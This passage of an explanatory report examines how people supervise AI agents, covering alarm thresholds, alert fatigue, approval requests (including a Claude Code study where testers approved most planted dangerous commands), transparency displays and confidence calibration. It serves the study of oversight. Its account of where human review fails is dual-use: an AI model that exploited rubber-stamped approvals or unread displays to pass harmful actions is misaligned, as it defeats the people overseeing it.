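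The supervisor followed the agent 70 times, ten more than the ideal. A supervisor who followed it equally often but chose the best cases would follow it for all 60 unfamiliar customers and ten familiar ones, and would average 75 right answers. Following the agent too often therefore loses five right answers, or 25% of the 20 that were available (the reliance loss), and following it in the wrong cases loses the other 15, or 75% (the discrimination loss). Telling this supervisor to trust the agent less could recover at most five answers, while pointing out which customers they know better than the agent does could recover all 20.

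Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. The original researchers had suspected that explanations failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. They did, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions. The size of that loss depends on what an ideal decision-maker could have known, which is hard to estimate when every question is different. A generous estimate makes people look worse at telling good advice from bad, but a more cautious one supported the same conclusions.

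When advice is a numerical estimate, a person can follow it partway. Researchers can measure this with the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who first guesses ten minutes, hears twenty and settles on fifteen has given the advice a weight of 0.5. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that, of the common measures of reliance it compares, only this one extends to numerical estimates. The weight of advice does not show whether moving towards the advice was a good idea.

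An AI can also offer a set of answers, such as three customers to whom a message might belong, with a guarantee that such sets contain the right answer 90% of the time on average. A person who chooses from the set relies only partly on the AI. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that it is unclear how much such sets help, because the guarantee has no simple connection to the person's goal. They propose a decision-theoretic standard here too. All these measures need a known right answer, so they are better suited to detecting a misaddressed message than to judging tone.

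### Why a person and a machine can do worse than the machine alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzes 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, with 370 measured effects. On average, people and AI working together did better than people alone but, contrary to a common assumption, worse than whichever was better, the person or the AI. The average shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

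The average combines results that varied by task. On decision tasks, combinations did worse than the better member alone. They did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, though few of the experiments tested these. Combinations outperformed the better member when people were better than the AI at the task, and fell short of it when the AI was better. AI has become better than people at many more tasks since the systems Vaccaro and colleagues studied, so more combinations today probably do worse than the AI alone.

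Overriding an AI's decisions improves them only when the AI is wrong, and otherwise makes them worse. An AI that is right 75% of the time gives three correct answers for every wrong one, so people must override wrong advice at three times the rate they override correct advice just to match the AI's accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. They had some ability to tell the two apart, but a ratio of 1.4 was too low to match the AI's accuracy.

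Later work suggests that people can learn to do better if they find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that most of the research gave people little chance to learn. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies that told people how their decisions turned out. Studies that paired this feedback with explanations from the AI showed a gain over the better of the human or the AI alone, while those that gave explanations without feedback showed a loss. The studies also differed in other ways, and the paper calls for experiments that vary feedback directly.

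Combining people's answers with a machine's can also improve accuracy, without asking anyone to judge the machine's advice. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models, covering over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed the two were more accurate than groups of either kind, because people and models made different errors that tended to cancel out. This method works for questions that several parties can answer separately, but it is less useful to a lone supervisor who has a minute to review each of an agent's actions.

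A supervisor can make more wrong decisions than the agent would have made alone and still be worth having, because a harmful action can waste far more time than a needless stop. If the agent acts harmlessly 99% of the time, the supervisor must stop harmful actions at 99 times the rate at which they stop harmless ones to avoid increasing the number of wrong decisions. But if a harmful action takes 400 minutes to repair and a needless stop wastes ten, the supervisor saves time once that ratio exceeds about 2.5, leaving aside the time spent checking.

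## Alarms and approval requests

A supervisor who cannot read all 500 of an agent's actions needs help choosing which ones to read. An alarm selects actions by comparing uncertain evidence with a threshold. For example, a program might give each action a risk score, using clues such as whether the agent has written to an address before, and sound the alarm whenever the score is above the threshold. Harmful actions tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap, because a new address may be correct.

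An alarm for a harmful action is a hit, and failing to raise one is a miss. An alarm for a harmless action is a false alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. To reduce both, a designer needs better evidence, for example from a program that also looks up each recipient in the customer database.

### How often an alarm is right

The table shows roughly the same detector at three thresholds. The hit and false alarm rates are invented.

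| Threshold | Harmful actions that set it off | Harmless actions that set it off | Alarms a day | Alarms that are right | Harmful actions missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 97% | 15% | 79 | 6% | 0.15 |
| Low | 90% | 5% | 29 | 15% | 0.5 |
| High | 70% | 1% | 8 | 41% | 1.5 |

At the low threshold, the alarm sounds for 90% of the five harmful actions each day (4.5 alarms) and 5% of the 495 harmless ones (about 25 alarms). About 85% of the alarms are therefore false, even though the detector is good, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. If half of all actions were harmful, 95% of its alarms would be correct.

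An alarm that is usually false can still be worth answering. If a harmful action takes 400 minutes to repair, the figure used earlier, an action flagged at the low threshold will need about 60 minutes of repair on average. A one-minute check therefore saves more time on average than it takes, even if the supervisor recognises only 2% of the harmful actions checked. Moving from the high threshold to the low one adds about 21 checks a day and flags one more harmful action, which is worthwhile for a supervisor who answers every alarm.

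But people do not answer every alarm. A supervisor who answers every alarm at the high threshold sees an average of 3.5 harmful actions a day. At the low threshold, they would have to answer 78% of the alarms to see as many. Whether the low threshold is better therefore depends on how much false alarms reduce the share of alarms that people answer.

### Responding to alarms and relying on silence

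In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Joachim Meyer distinguishes compliance, which means acting on an alarm, from reliance, which means staying relaxed while the alarm is silent. This sense of reliance is narrower than the usual one. One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance, because they make an alarm less believable, and missed hazards to reduce reliance, because they make silence less believable.

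*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge, and had to press a key when the gauge left its permitted range. Telling whether it was out of range took some mental arithmetic. A fault occurred in half of the 80 trials.

One group of eight students had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that were right on 60% of trials. One of these alarms caught all 40 faults but also gave 32 false alarms, while the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 faults. The students in these two groups knew which kind of error to expect.

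Students with the perfect alarm took 0.41 seconds to respond to a true alarm. Those whose alarm missed faults were just as quick, at 0.37 seconds, but those who had received false alarms took 1.69 seconds, apparently because they checked the gauge first. As expected, false alarms reduced compliance but misses did not.

Both kinds of error seemed to reduce reliance. Students whose alarm missed faults followed the target less accurately than those with the perfect alarm, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. Students with false alarms also followed it less accurately, even while their alarm was silent. This was surprising because their alarm never missed a fault, so they had no need to watch the gauge then. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and may come to regard the whole system as error-prone.

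Results from other experiments differ on how far this damage extends. In 2009, Stephen Rice had people search aerial photographs for weapons and found that false alarms and misses each reduced both compliance and reliance, though to different degrees. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a Flinders University thesis, describes a baggage-screening experiment that used a 95% accurate aid and found no evidence that false alarms hurt performance more than misses did. The evidence that false alarms make people slower to act on alarms is stronger than the evidence that they are always the worse error.

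### When an alarm is worse than none

In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, students who received false alarms also detected faults less accurately than students with no alarm. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated how reliable an aid must be to help. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies, scored each by whether an imperfect aid had significantly helped or hurt, and fitted a line to the scores. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70% reliability (95% confidence interval: 63% to 77%).

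Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration, using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. Their 34 comparisons came from 12 studies, nine of which Wickens and Dixon had also used. They obtained

effect of the aid = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

where an effect of zero means that people did equally well with and without the aid. The line crosses zero at 65%, which seems to confirm the earlier result, but the confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%. Reliability also explained only 24% of the variation in the effects.

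All the negative effects came from two studies by the same research group, one of them the experiment by Dixon and colleagues. Without these studies, there would be no crossing point. In both, people had other work to do alongside the task with the alarm. People with only one task sometimes did much better with an aid even when most of its alarms were false. In one visual search experiment that Rein and colleagues included, the aid helped even though only 23% of its alarms were correct.

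The 70% figure is also hard to apply when harm is rare, because reliability in these studies means the share of all cases that the aid gets right. An alarm that never sounded would be correct for about 99% of the agent's actions but would miss every harmful one. Rein and colleagues had this problem with software that warns air traffic controllers about aircraft on conflicting courses. The software met their 65% standard if they counted every aircraft pair for which it had correctly given no warning, but not if they left those pairs out. The number of alarms, the share that are right and the number of misses are more useful to the agent's supervisor than a single reliability figure.

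Designers cannot count on people to stop relying on a bad alarm. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* notes that people may continue to depend on an aid after it has become so unreliable that they would do better to ignore it.

### Graded alarms

People who receive many false alarms tend either to ignore alarms or to check every one. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey point out that ignoring alarms is unsafe and checking all of them takes time from other work. They studied a possible remedy, the likelihood alarm, which indicates how probable a problem is.

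A designer could build one for the AI agent by using both the low and high thresholds. Actions above the high threshold would produce a "likely harmful" alarm, and those between the thresholds a "possibly harmful" one. The 29 daily alarms would then divide into about eight "likely" alarms, which are right 41% of the time, and 21 "possible" ones, which are right 5% of the time. A busy supervisor could check the likely ones at once and the possible ones later, as long as the agent held those actions until then.

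Adding stages to an alarm does not necessarily reduce misses. *Do we really need more stages?* compared graded alarms with ordinary ones while people did two tasks at once. A four-stage alarm and an ordinary alarm with a high threshold both helped people tell real problems from false ones better than an ordinary alarm with a low threshold did. But people with the high-threshold alarm missed the fewest problems, even though the alarm itself missed more. They must have responded to it often enough to make up for its extra misses. In the agent's case, the high-threshold alarm would lead to fewer misses only if the supervisor answered low-threshold alarms less than 78% as often as high-threshold ones, assuming that the supervisor finds nothing while the alarm is silent.

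### Alert fatigue in hospitals

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and overdue tests. *Alert fatigue*, a primer from the U.S. Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, explains that most of these warnings are clinically unimportant, and that doctors who ignore them come to ignore the critical ones too.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 allergy alerts shown at a large Alabama hospital in 2023. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 98.9% of all the alerts and 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening.

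Many of these overrides were probably justified. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the prescribed drug, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital could potentially suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts safely. This assumes that patients tolerated the drugs they had received, which the study did not check.

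The small effect of severity is more worrying. Prescribers may have examined the life-threatening alerts more carefully and found nearly all of them false too. But some doctors at the hospital said they often knew a false alert was coming and dismissed it by choosing a meaningless reason from the menu.

Alert fatigue could arise because people receive too many alerts at once or because they grow used to them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared these explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in New York. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year.

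Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, and clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders. This suggests that removing repeated alerts would help more than changing how old ones look. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were but did not vary the number of reminders experimentally, so other differences between clinicians may explain part of the result.

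Override rates alone can't measure alert fatigue, because some overrides are justified. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that only one of 22 systematic reviews defined alert fatigue in a measurable way, and that review used the number of alerts. Ray and colleagues propose looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. This requires someone to decide which responses were appropriate, which is much more work than counting overrides.

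*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable patient monitors. Thirty studies reported mainly negative effects and 14 reported positive ones. In some hospitals, staff had deliberately disabled or avoided alarms because nurses had previously been unable to cope with them.

### Approval requests as alarms

An agent that asks permission for every action works like an alarm with its threshold at zero. It flags every harmful action, but only 1% of its 500 daily requests concern one. If supervisors respond to these requests as doctors do to allergy alerts, they will approve most of the harmful actions.

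Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests to take individual actions. This figure doesn't show that they approve carelessly. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, and if 1% of actions were harmful, a perfect supervisor would approve 99%.

Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they do not approve everything by habit. But someone may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, while they have little reason to disagree with a routine command. The difference between 39% and 3% is therefore partly due to what the agent asks them to approve.

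Many users, like the hospital staff, have themselves reduced the number of requests. By June 2026, 62% had either used a mode that skips approval or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips approval.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. In each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did nothing dangerous. The researchers gave the same commands to auto mode, Claude Code's automatic check, which is designed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment.

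| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automatic check stopped 89%. Using both would have stopped 89.6%, so in this test human review added almost nothing to the check.

The testers were not working on their own projects and may have realised that the test environment contained nothing worth protecting. A programmer whose own files were at risk would have more reason to read each request. But other features of the test should have made people more careful than usual. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and the planted command was clearly dangerous. A message sent to the wrong customer, whose name resembled the right one's, would be harder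 for a person or the automatic check to spot.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. This looks like the vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who clicked through requests quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests, which would exaggerate the decline.

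Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. The study appeared in its announcement of auto mode as the default, which also promotes the check as a way to get more work done. An outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which offers some protection against bias. More importantly, Anthropic does not report how often the check blocked harmless commands in the same test, even though a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

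Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions in which people approved actions manually, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automatic check. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but an AI model graded the harm, and users who chose the automatic check may have been doing different work.

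None of these weaknesses seems large enough to explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%. For clearly dangerous commands, an automatic check probably protects much better than a person answering a long series of requests. The same gap may not hold for mistakes that can only be spotted by knowing the customer or the purpose of the work.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business runs on. This advice is hard to reconcile with the finding that testers stopped only about one dangerous command in seven, unless people examine a few important requests much more carefully than dozens of routine ones. They plausibly do, but even early on the testers stopped only 17% of dangerous commands, and the experiment did not test rare requests that people knew to be important.

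### What to ask about, and how often

Designers can reduce the number of requests by having the agent ask only when an action's risk score is high. At the high threshold, the supervisor of the 500-action agent would receive eight requests a day instead of 500, but 1.5 harmful actions a day would go through without a request. The supervisor would also see less of the agent's ordinary work.

Ancker and colleagues' results suggest cutting repeated requests first. But the same command can be safe in one place and harmful in another. For example, sending code to a team's private repository may be routine, while sending it to a public one may reveal company secrets. Anthropic's automatic check therefore takes the destination into account, and ignores users' standing permissions if they are broad enough to allow almost any command. A simple "don't ask again" button lacks this protection.

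Another option is to sort actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo them. The agent might move files freely but ask before sending a message, which nobody can reliably take back. In the earlier breakdown, 100 messages included four of the five harmful actions, so asking only about messages would cut the requests by 80% and still cover most of the harm. It would miss the one harmful record edit, which is acceptable only if someone notices the mistake while they can still reverse it. Sorting also fails when several harmless-looking steps together do something irreversible.

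People do not pay attention just because the stakes are high. Only 4% of the message requests would concern a harmful action, and the Alabama prescribers overrode nearly all the alerts about life-threatening reactions. Sorting by stakes probably works best when combined with evidence that a particular action is suspicious. Hospitals have tried ranking alerts by severity, requiring a reason for overrides and using machine learning to suppress alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that each proved feasible, but only in single-site studies.

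Some actions may be too dangerous for the agent even to request approval. Anthropic's check is meant never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This prevents users from approving such actions out of habit, but creates extra work when the action is legitimate.

Grouping related actions replaces many small interruptions with a few larger ones. If the agent presented its 100 messages in ten batches of ten, and the four harmful ones were scattered at random, about 35% of the batches would contain at least one, so the supervisor would have reason to refuse far more often than with single messages. But the supervisor would still have to read 100 addresses, and one wrong address is easier to overlook in a list. Refusing a whole batch would also delay up to nine harmless messages, so the supervisor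 needs a way to remove one message and approve the rest.

When an agent asks for approval of its plan, the supervisor can correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. If the agent proposes to email every customer when it should email only those with unpaid invoices, one refusal could prevent hundreds of mistakes. But reviewing a plan can't catch errors that arise only when the agent carries it out. A supervisor could carefully consider and approve a plan to send each customer their invoice, and the agent could still pick the wrong customer from two with similar names. The agent therefore still needs a check on the address when it sends each message.

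## What the system shows and says about itself

A supervisor usually judges an approval request from a description of the action, which an AI agent often writes itself. The supervised system also produces progress displays, plans, summaries and statements of confidence. These can direct the supervisor's attention to the few actions that need it, if they are accurate and the supervisor has time to read them.

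### Three levels of transparency

Transparency is the extent to which a system shows its state, reasons, expected next steps and uncertainty. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory report *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sorts this information into three levels modelled on Endsley's levels of situation awareness. The table applies them to an AI agent about to send an invoice.

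| Level | What the display contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goal and proposed action | Sending invoice 2214 to Anna Berg |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it considered | Two customers are called Berg, and this one placed an order in November |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain it is | She will receive the invoice and her account file. Nobody can recall the message. Chance of a wrong recipient: 10% |

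Endsley's levels describe what a person knows, while Chen and colleagues' levels describe what the machine displays. Endsley's levels also build on one another, but Chen and colleagues do not think a supervisor always needs all three levels of display. Someone in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its expected result. This proposal is plausible, but it was not an experimental finding.

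Chen and colleagues did not expect transparency to raise trust. If a display reveals that an agent often confuses customers with similar names, the supervisor should trust the agent less. They expected more information to increase workload, because the supervisor would have more to read, unless designers used graphics or had the computer do some of the supervisor's calculations.

### Choosing between plans for unmanned vehicles

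Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the model on people directing simulated unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second. Participants chose between the two while keeping track of the vehicles and incoming intelligence messages. They completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of the eight missions at each level, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

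The simplest display contained only the plan. The second added the agent's reasons, such as the speed and capabilities of each vehicle. The third also showed uncertainty, by making parts of a diagram see-through and including notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

The acceptance and rejection rates below come from *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency. The last column is calculated from those rates, given that the agent was right in five out of eight missions.

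| Display | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Someone who always followed the agent would have been right 62.5% of the time, and even participants with the simplest display did slightly better. Seeing the agent's reasons helped participants accept right plans and reject wrong ones, while seeing its uncertainty helped almost entirely with rejecting wrong ones. Participants took no longer to decide with the fuller displays, and their workload did not rise by either their own ratings or objective measures.

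Other early experiments were less encouraging. In one by Julia Wright and colleagues, which Bhaskara reviews, people guided a convoy and received advice to change route. They accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the advice included a reason, such as dense fog in the area. When the display also gave the age of the fog report, the improvement disappeared, apparently because people did not know how to interpret a report that was an hour old. In another experiment, by Anthony Selkowitz and colleagues, people who watched a robot understood it better when the display included predicted outcomes, but not when it also included uncertainty.

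The most informative later experiment is in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024). In it, 131 students chose between two vehicles in 200 missions, with advice from a program that was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, bar graphs showed how the program had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. When the advice was wrong, the program had missed a condition or miscalculated its effect, and a careful student could find the mistake by comparing the graphs with the map.

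Among students who saw no confidence labels, the graphs raised acceptance of right advice from 85% to 91% and cut the time for a correct decision from 11.9 to 10.7 seconds. Rejection of wrong advice hardly changed, at 72% without the graphs and 73% with them. The students had become more inclined to agree with the program. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a later experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

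If the supervisor of the 500-action agent reviewed every action, a rise from 85% to 91% in acceptance of harmless actions would avoid about 30 needless stops a day. But a rise from 72% to 73% in rejection of harmful actions would stop only one more harmful action every 20 days.

Mercado's participants may have gained more than Tatasciore's students because they had information that the agent had not used. When a display lists an agent's reasons, someone who knows the commander's intent can see that it is missing from the list. Tatasciore's students had to find a mistake in the program's working within 25 seconds. A supervisor who already knows that Anna Berg closed her account last week is in a similar position to Mercado's participants, while one who would have to look everything up is closer to Tatasciore's students.

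High reliability may also stop people from reading the display. In an earlier experiment that Tatasciore and colleagues describe, students learned before each block of missions how reliable the advice would be. Transparency helped them reject wrong advice when they knew reliability was low, but not when they knew it was high. The AI agent, at 99% harmless, is more reliable than the advice in any of these experiments.

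Transparency does not make up for a lack of time. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* compared decisions made under 25-second and 12-second limits. People were less accurate and reported more workload under the tighter limit, even with the fuller display. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that extra information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation, although people seemed to study it harder without one.

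### Displaying uncertainty

Some of Tatasciore's students also saw a confidence label on each piece of the program's advice. They knew that "highly confident" advice was right 90% of the time and "somewhat confident" advice 60% of the time. The labels did not improve their decisions overall.

The students did respond to the labels. They rejected 74% of wrong advice when the program was somewhat confident and 64% when it was highly confident. But they also accepted less of the right advice when confidence was lower (87% compared with 91%). They changed how readily they agreed without getting better at telling right advice from wrong.

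The labels could add little. In practice missions without advice, the students chose correctly about 83% of the time. Someone who followed all the highly confident advice and made the other choices alone, with that same accuracy, would have been right about 86% of the time. The students with labels were right about 85% of the time, and those without about 84%. The result therefore does not rule out a benefit where people have much less information than the machine.

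Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found no benefit from confidence estimates in a simulated task of steering a ship clear of another. Explaining beforehand what the program took into account did seem to help. People who knew that it considered the rules of navigation followed its mostly correct advice more often and steered more safely than people in an earlier experiment. The program in that experiment had not considered those rules, however, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement.

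Confidence displays have helped professionals in at least one study. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence in each case were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. However, many said they rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

### What transparency costs in attention

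Systematic reviews mostly find that transparency does not add to workload. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 papers and found increased workload in only two. In one, people's eyes rested longer on the fuller displays. In the other, people rated the work as more demanding, probably because they had more text to read.

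The review found the clearest benefits when people had to accept or reject a proposal, and some benefit when they supervised a system and intervened. The evidence was unclear for people who only monitored. Twelve of the papers used participants who were not experts in the task, and only five measured awareness, workload and performance together.

In an experiment by Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson, included in the review, licensed nuclear operators watched an automatic agent start up a simulated plant. Separate displays of the agent's activities did not improve the operators' awareness or change their workload, and the operators became worse at detecting deviations in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the displays may have drawn attention away from the plant.

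Two meta-analyses reached different conclusions about how transparency affects performance. According to Pharmer and colleagues, Sargent and colleagues found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, and made people depend more on the automation. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. The results probably differ partly because the two analyses included different experiments.

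When advice is usually right, a display that merely makes people agree more often will raise their average accuracy, as happened with Tatasciore's students. But the supervisor's main job is to catch the rare wrong action, so designers should look separately at how often people reject wrong advice.

Small delays also add up over 500 actions a day. If a fuller display takes ten extra seconds to read, reading it for every action adds 83 minutes, compared with just over three minutes for 20 selected actions.

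### A display for the 500-action agent

*From Review to Reuse* (2026) draws three principles from earlier work on agent displays: give an overview and show individual steps when needed, keep every step traceable, and use transparency and interruptions selectively because both take effort. The invented display below follows these principles. It shows the middle of the working day, when the agent has carried out or proposed 250 actions.

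| Part of the screen | Number | What the supervisor sees before opening anything |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a decision | 2 | Invoice 2214 to Anna Berg: two customers have this surname, and nobody can recall the message. Delete the folder "Old exports": no complete copy found |
| Done, but with an unexpected result | 1 | Customer record 881: the phone number changed, though the task was to correct the address. The supervisor can undo this |
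| Done, result not checked | 17 | A count for each task |
| Done, result checked | 230 | A count for each task |

Opening a line would show the three levels of information for that action, with the original message or record beside the agent's description of it. The third row separates unchecked results from checked ones to prevent omission errors.

The results should come from a program that inspects the records, not from the agent's own report. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface built on this principle for agents that operate ordinary applications. It shows the result the user wants, the facts that must stay the same and what the application currently contains. A separate AI model checks fresh screenshots before the interface marks a task as complete. The interface also labels actions as reversible, irreversible or "compensatable", meaning that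 a further action can make up for them, such as sending a correction after a mistaken announcement.

In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, 37 people used this interface and a conversational one to follow recordings of agents at work. The agents did equally well in both conditions, but people reported more trust and more control over recovery with the new interface. Greater trust may be reasonable when mistakes are easier to undo, but it is not evidence that people would catch more of them.

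Putting exceptions first also has the weakness of any alarm, because a program has to recognise the exceptions and can miss some. If the database contains the wrong address for a customer, a message to that address matches the database and goes into the last row, so the supervisor still needs to check a few actions in that row at random.

### When "80% sure" should mean 80%

AI models can also describe their uncertainty in words or numbers. An agent's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that developers should make calibration a main target of training and testing. Agents especially need calibration because they repeatedly decide whether to act, look for more evidence, check a result or ask for help.

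To measure calibration, researchers group answers by stated confidence and count how many in each group are right. Suppose the agent states its confidence in the address of each message. It sends 1,000 messages in ten days, and 40 go to the wrong person.

| Stated confidence | Messages | Right address | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | 784 | 98% |
| 90% | 150 | 138 | 92% |
| 80% | 50 | 38 | 76% |

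Of the 50 messages at 80%, 40 should have had the right address and 38 did, so the gap in that bin is four percentage points. Expected calibration error, a common summary, averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Here it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.3 points, which is very good.

A supervisor who checked every message with confidence below 99% would read 20 a day but still miss 16 of the 40 errors, because the agent reported 99% confidence in those addresses. A supervisor needs more than calibration to choose which messages to check. An agent that reported 96% confidence in every address would be perfectly calibrated, but the supervisor could not use its confidence to choose among them.

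The missing quality is discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers often measure it with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The invented agent scores about 0.72.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that language models typically score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. At this level, a model has to withhold many right answers to avoid errors. In one of the paper's examples, a model that is wrong 25% of the time has to withhold more than half of its right answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. Out of 1,000 answers, it would withhold at least 375 right ones to remove about 230 wrong ones.

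An agent that asks for help whenever it is unsure faces the same trade-off as an alarm system, and most of its requests can turn out to be unnecessary.

### What readers infer from the wording

A model may have useful information about its uncertainty that never reaches the reader. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Mark Steyvers and colleagues had people read a model's answers and explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the confidence implied by the probabilities the model assigned to its possible answers.

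People who read the models' usual explanations tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. They also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

The researchers then tested explanations that expressed different degrees of certainty. When they selected the wording that matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones for all three models, though a gap remained. The researchers applied this selection rule to answers they had already collected, and had not yet tested a system that chose its wording while people were using it.

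Stated uncertainty is probably most useful when the supervisor has no quick way to check the answer. That may explain the apparent conflict with the experiments in which confidence labels brought no benefit. Steyvers's participants had little besides the explanation to go on, while Tatasciore's students could work out the answer from the map.

Phrases of doubt can affect decisions as well as estimates. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with the help of an AI search engine. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with the answers less and got more of the questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. First-person doubt reduced people's reliance on wrong answers but did not eliminate it.

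A warning about possible errors can help only if it is rare enough to be informative. If an agent begins every summary with "I may have made mistakes", the warning doesn't help its supervisor decide which messages to open.

### Guessing or declining to answer

A model that lacks the information to answer a question can either guess or decline to answer. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, most leading models seldom decline. As a result, they answer more questions but also give more wrong answers.

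The share of a model's answers that are wrong depends both on how often it guesses and on how many questions it can answer correctly without guessing. Suppose one model can answer 80 questions in 100 correctly without guessing, and guesses wrongly on 12 of the rest. Of its 92 answers, 13% are wrong. A second model can answer only 50 this way and guesses wrongly on two of the rest, so 4% of its 52 answers are wrong. A supervisor has more reason to doubt any particular answer from the first model, even though it answers more questions correctly.

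Addressing a message also differs from answering from memory, because an agent can look up the address in the customer database. A model that guesses when answering from memory may still look up addresses reliably, so an organisation would have to test its agent on the actual task.

### Why an agent's own account can mislead

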